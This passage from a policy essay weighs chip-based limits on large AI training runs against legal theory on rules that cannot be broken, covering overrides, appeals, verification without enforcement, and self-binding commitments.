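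If the states could not cooperate, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly permit forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. But either bloc, rather than just one, could then stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

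Publishing a chip's code and requiring shared signatures also solve different problems. A Chinese engineer can inspect the code to confirm that the chip will obey whoever holds certain keys, but China's government needs to hold one of those keys to have a say in what the chip does. The H20 offered neither protection. An American licensing system with published code would offer only the ability to inspect, and inspection would confirm that Washington could turn the chip off.

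### Making a violation impossible

Even if every state trusted the chips, a rule that nobody could break would differ from an ordinary law. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig explained that a law threatens a penalty after the act, so people can still choose to break it. Software and physical barriers, which he called architecture, work immediately and need no judge. They can also block acts that the law allows. For instance, American copyright law lets a critic copy a short passage for a review, but a digital lock may prevent all copying.

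Edward Cheng was more favourable in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006), arguing that governments rely too heavily on prohibitions and penalties when they could instead change the conditions in which people act. A speed bump slows drivers even when no police officer is watching. It also treats all drivers alike, whereas an officer can choose whom to stop.

Michael Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) discusses the extreme case of prevention, in which a crime cannot be committed at all, using the example of cars that would detect alcohol and not start for a drunk driver. If that driver were escaping a wildfire, a court could accept that breaking the law was necessary, but the car still would not start. Similarly, a laboratory might urgently need to finish training an unevaluated model during an epidemic, and chips that blocked such training would prevent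 it from doing so.

A logged override, like the one in some speed limiters, would allow such exceptions but would not stop a determined developer. If a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, someone outside the company would have to approve the override. A few judges or officials on call could do this within hours, a tolerable delay for a training run that takes weeks.

In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain worried about devices that their makers can still alter after selling them. After the satellite television company EchoStar lost a patent case in 2006, a court ordered it to disable the recording function in most of the affected video recorders already in customers' homes, although the customers had not been parties to the case. An appeals court put the order on hold. Zittrain also warned that more effective enforcement makes officials' mistakes more harmful, because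 everyone has to comply even when officials misread the law.

Blocking a chip raises the same problem if the owner gets a hearing only after the chip has stopped. With a FLOP limit, the hearing could come first. In the 29-day example, the chips could warn the developer when the count reached half the limit, about two weeks before the run stopped. If the tribunal needed longer, raising the limit temporarily by 10% would add nearly three days. An early hearing would not be possible with a program that checked each job as it arrived, because the owner would have no warning and could appeal only after a job was blocked.

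People also test bad laws by disobeying them. A prosecution gives a court the chance to strike the law down, and a jury may refuse to convict. If nobody can break the rule, no such trial can take place. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword objects on moral grounds in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), arguing that when technology leaves people only one option, they can no longer choose to do the right thing or refuse on grounds of conscience.

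Chip owners could still challenge a rule without breaking it. They could sue over a blocked run, and regulators could publish how many runs the chips had stopped and why. If rules expired unless lawmakers renewed them, someone would have to defend each one regularly. These remedies would help a company with 100,000 chips and a legal department much more than a student whose experiment is blocked, which is a good reason to exempt small clusters.

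Brownsword also holds that a regulator's first responsibility is to protect the basic conditions of human life, and accepts that this can justify technological controls. A narrow limit on the largest training runs might qualify if the danger is as serious as its supporters believe. It would also take very little moral choice away from ordinary people. The same argument could not justify using the chips against copyright infringement or political speech, but such rules would be very easy to add once the mechanism existed. The law and, as far as possible, the firmware would therefore have to keep the mechanism's scope narrow.

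### Verification without enforcement

If chips only verified claims, officials could not stop anyone's work by withholding a signature or changing a rule. Aarne and Petrie stress that users would always know what they were proving and could refuse, for example if the demand was illegal. A government could still threaten to fine an owner who refused, but the owner could contest the fine in court while the chips kept running.

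Petrie and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that verification alone would give states no new coercive power. With verification, a government that previously could not tell whether companies were obeying a bad rule could demand reliable proof, which would make its existing penalties more effective. It would still have to find each company and pursue it separately.

The drawback of this restraint is that the forbidden run can continue during the dispute. If the regulator asks for proof on day 20 of the 29-day run, the developer refuses, and a court takes two weeks to order an answer, the run will have been over for five days by the time the order comes. If the court instead ordered the developer to suspend the run at once, officials would still have to enforce that order themselves.

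Binding commitments could be a partial solution. If owners locked their own chips, the chips would block violations without giving any government control over them. But a developer who planned to exceed the limit could decline to lock its chips.
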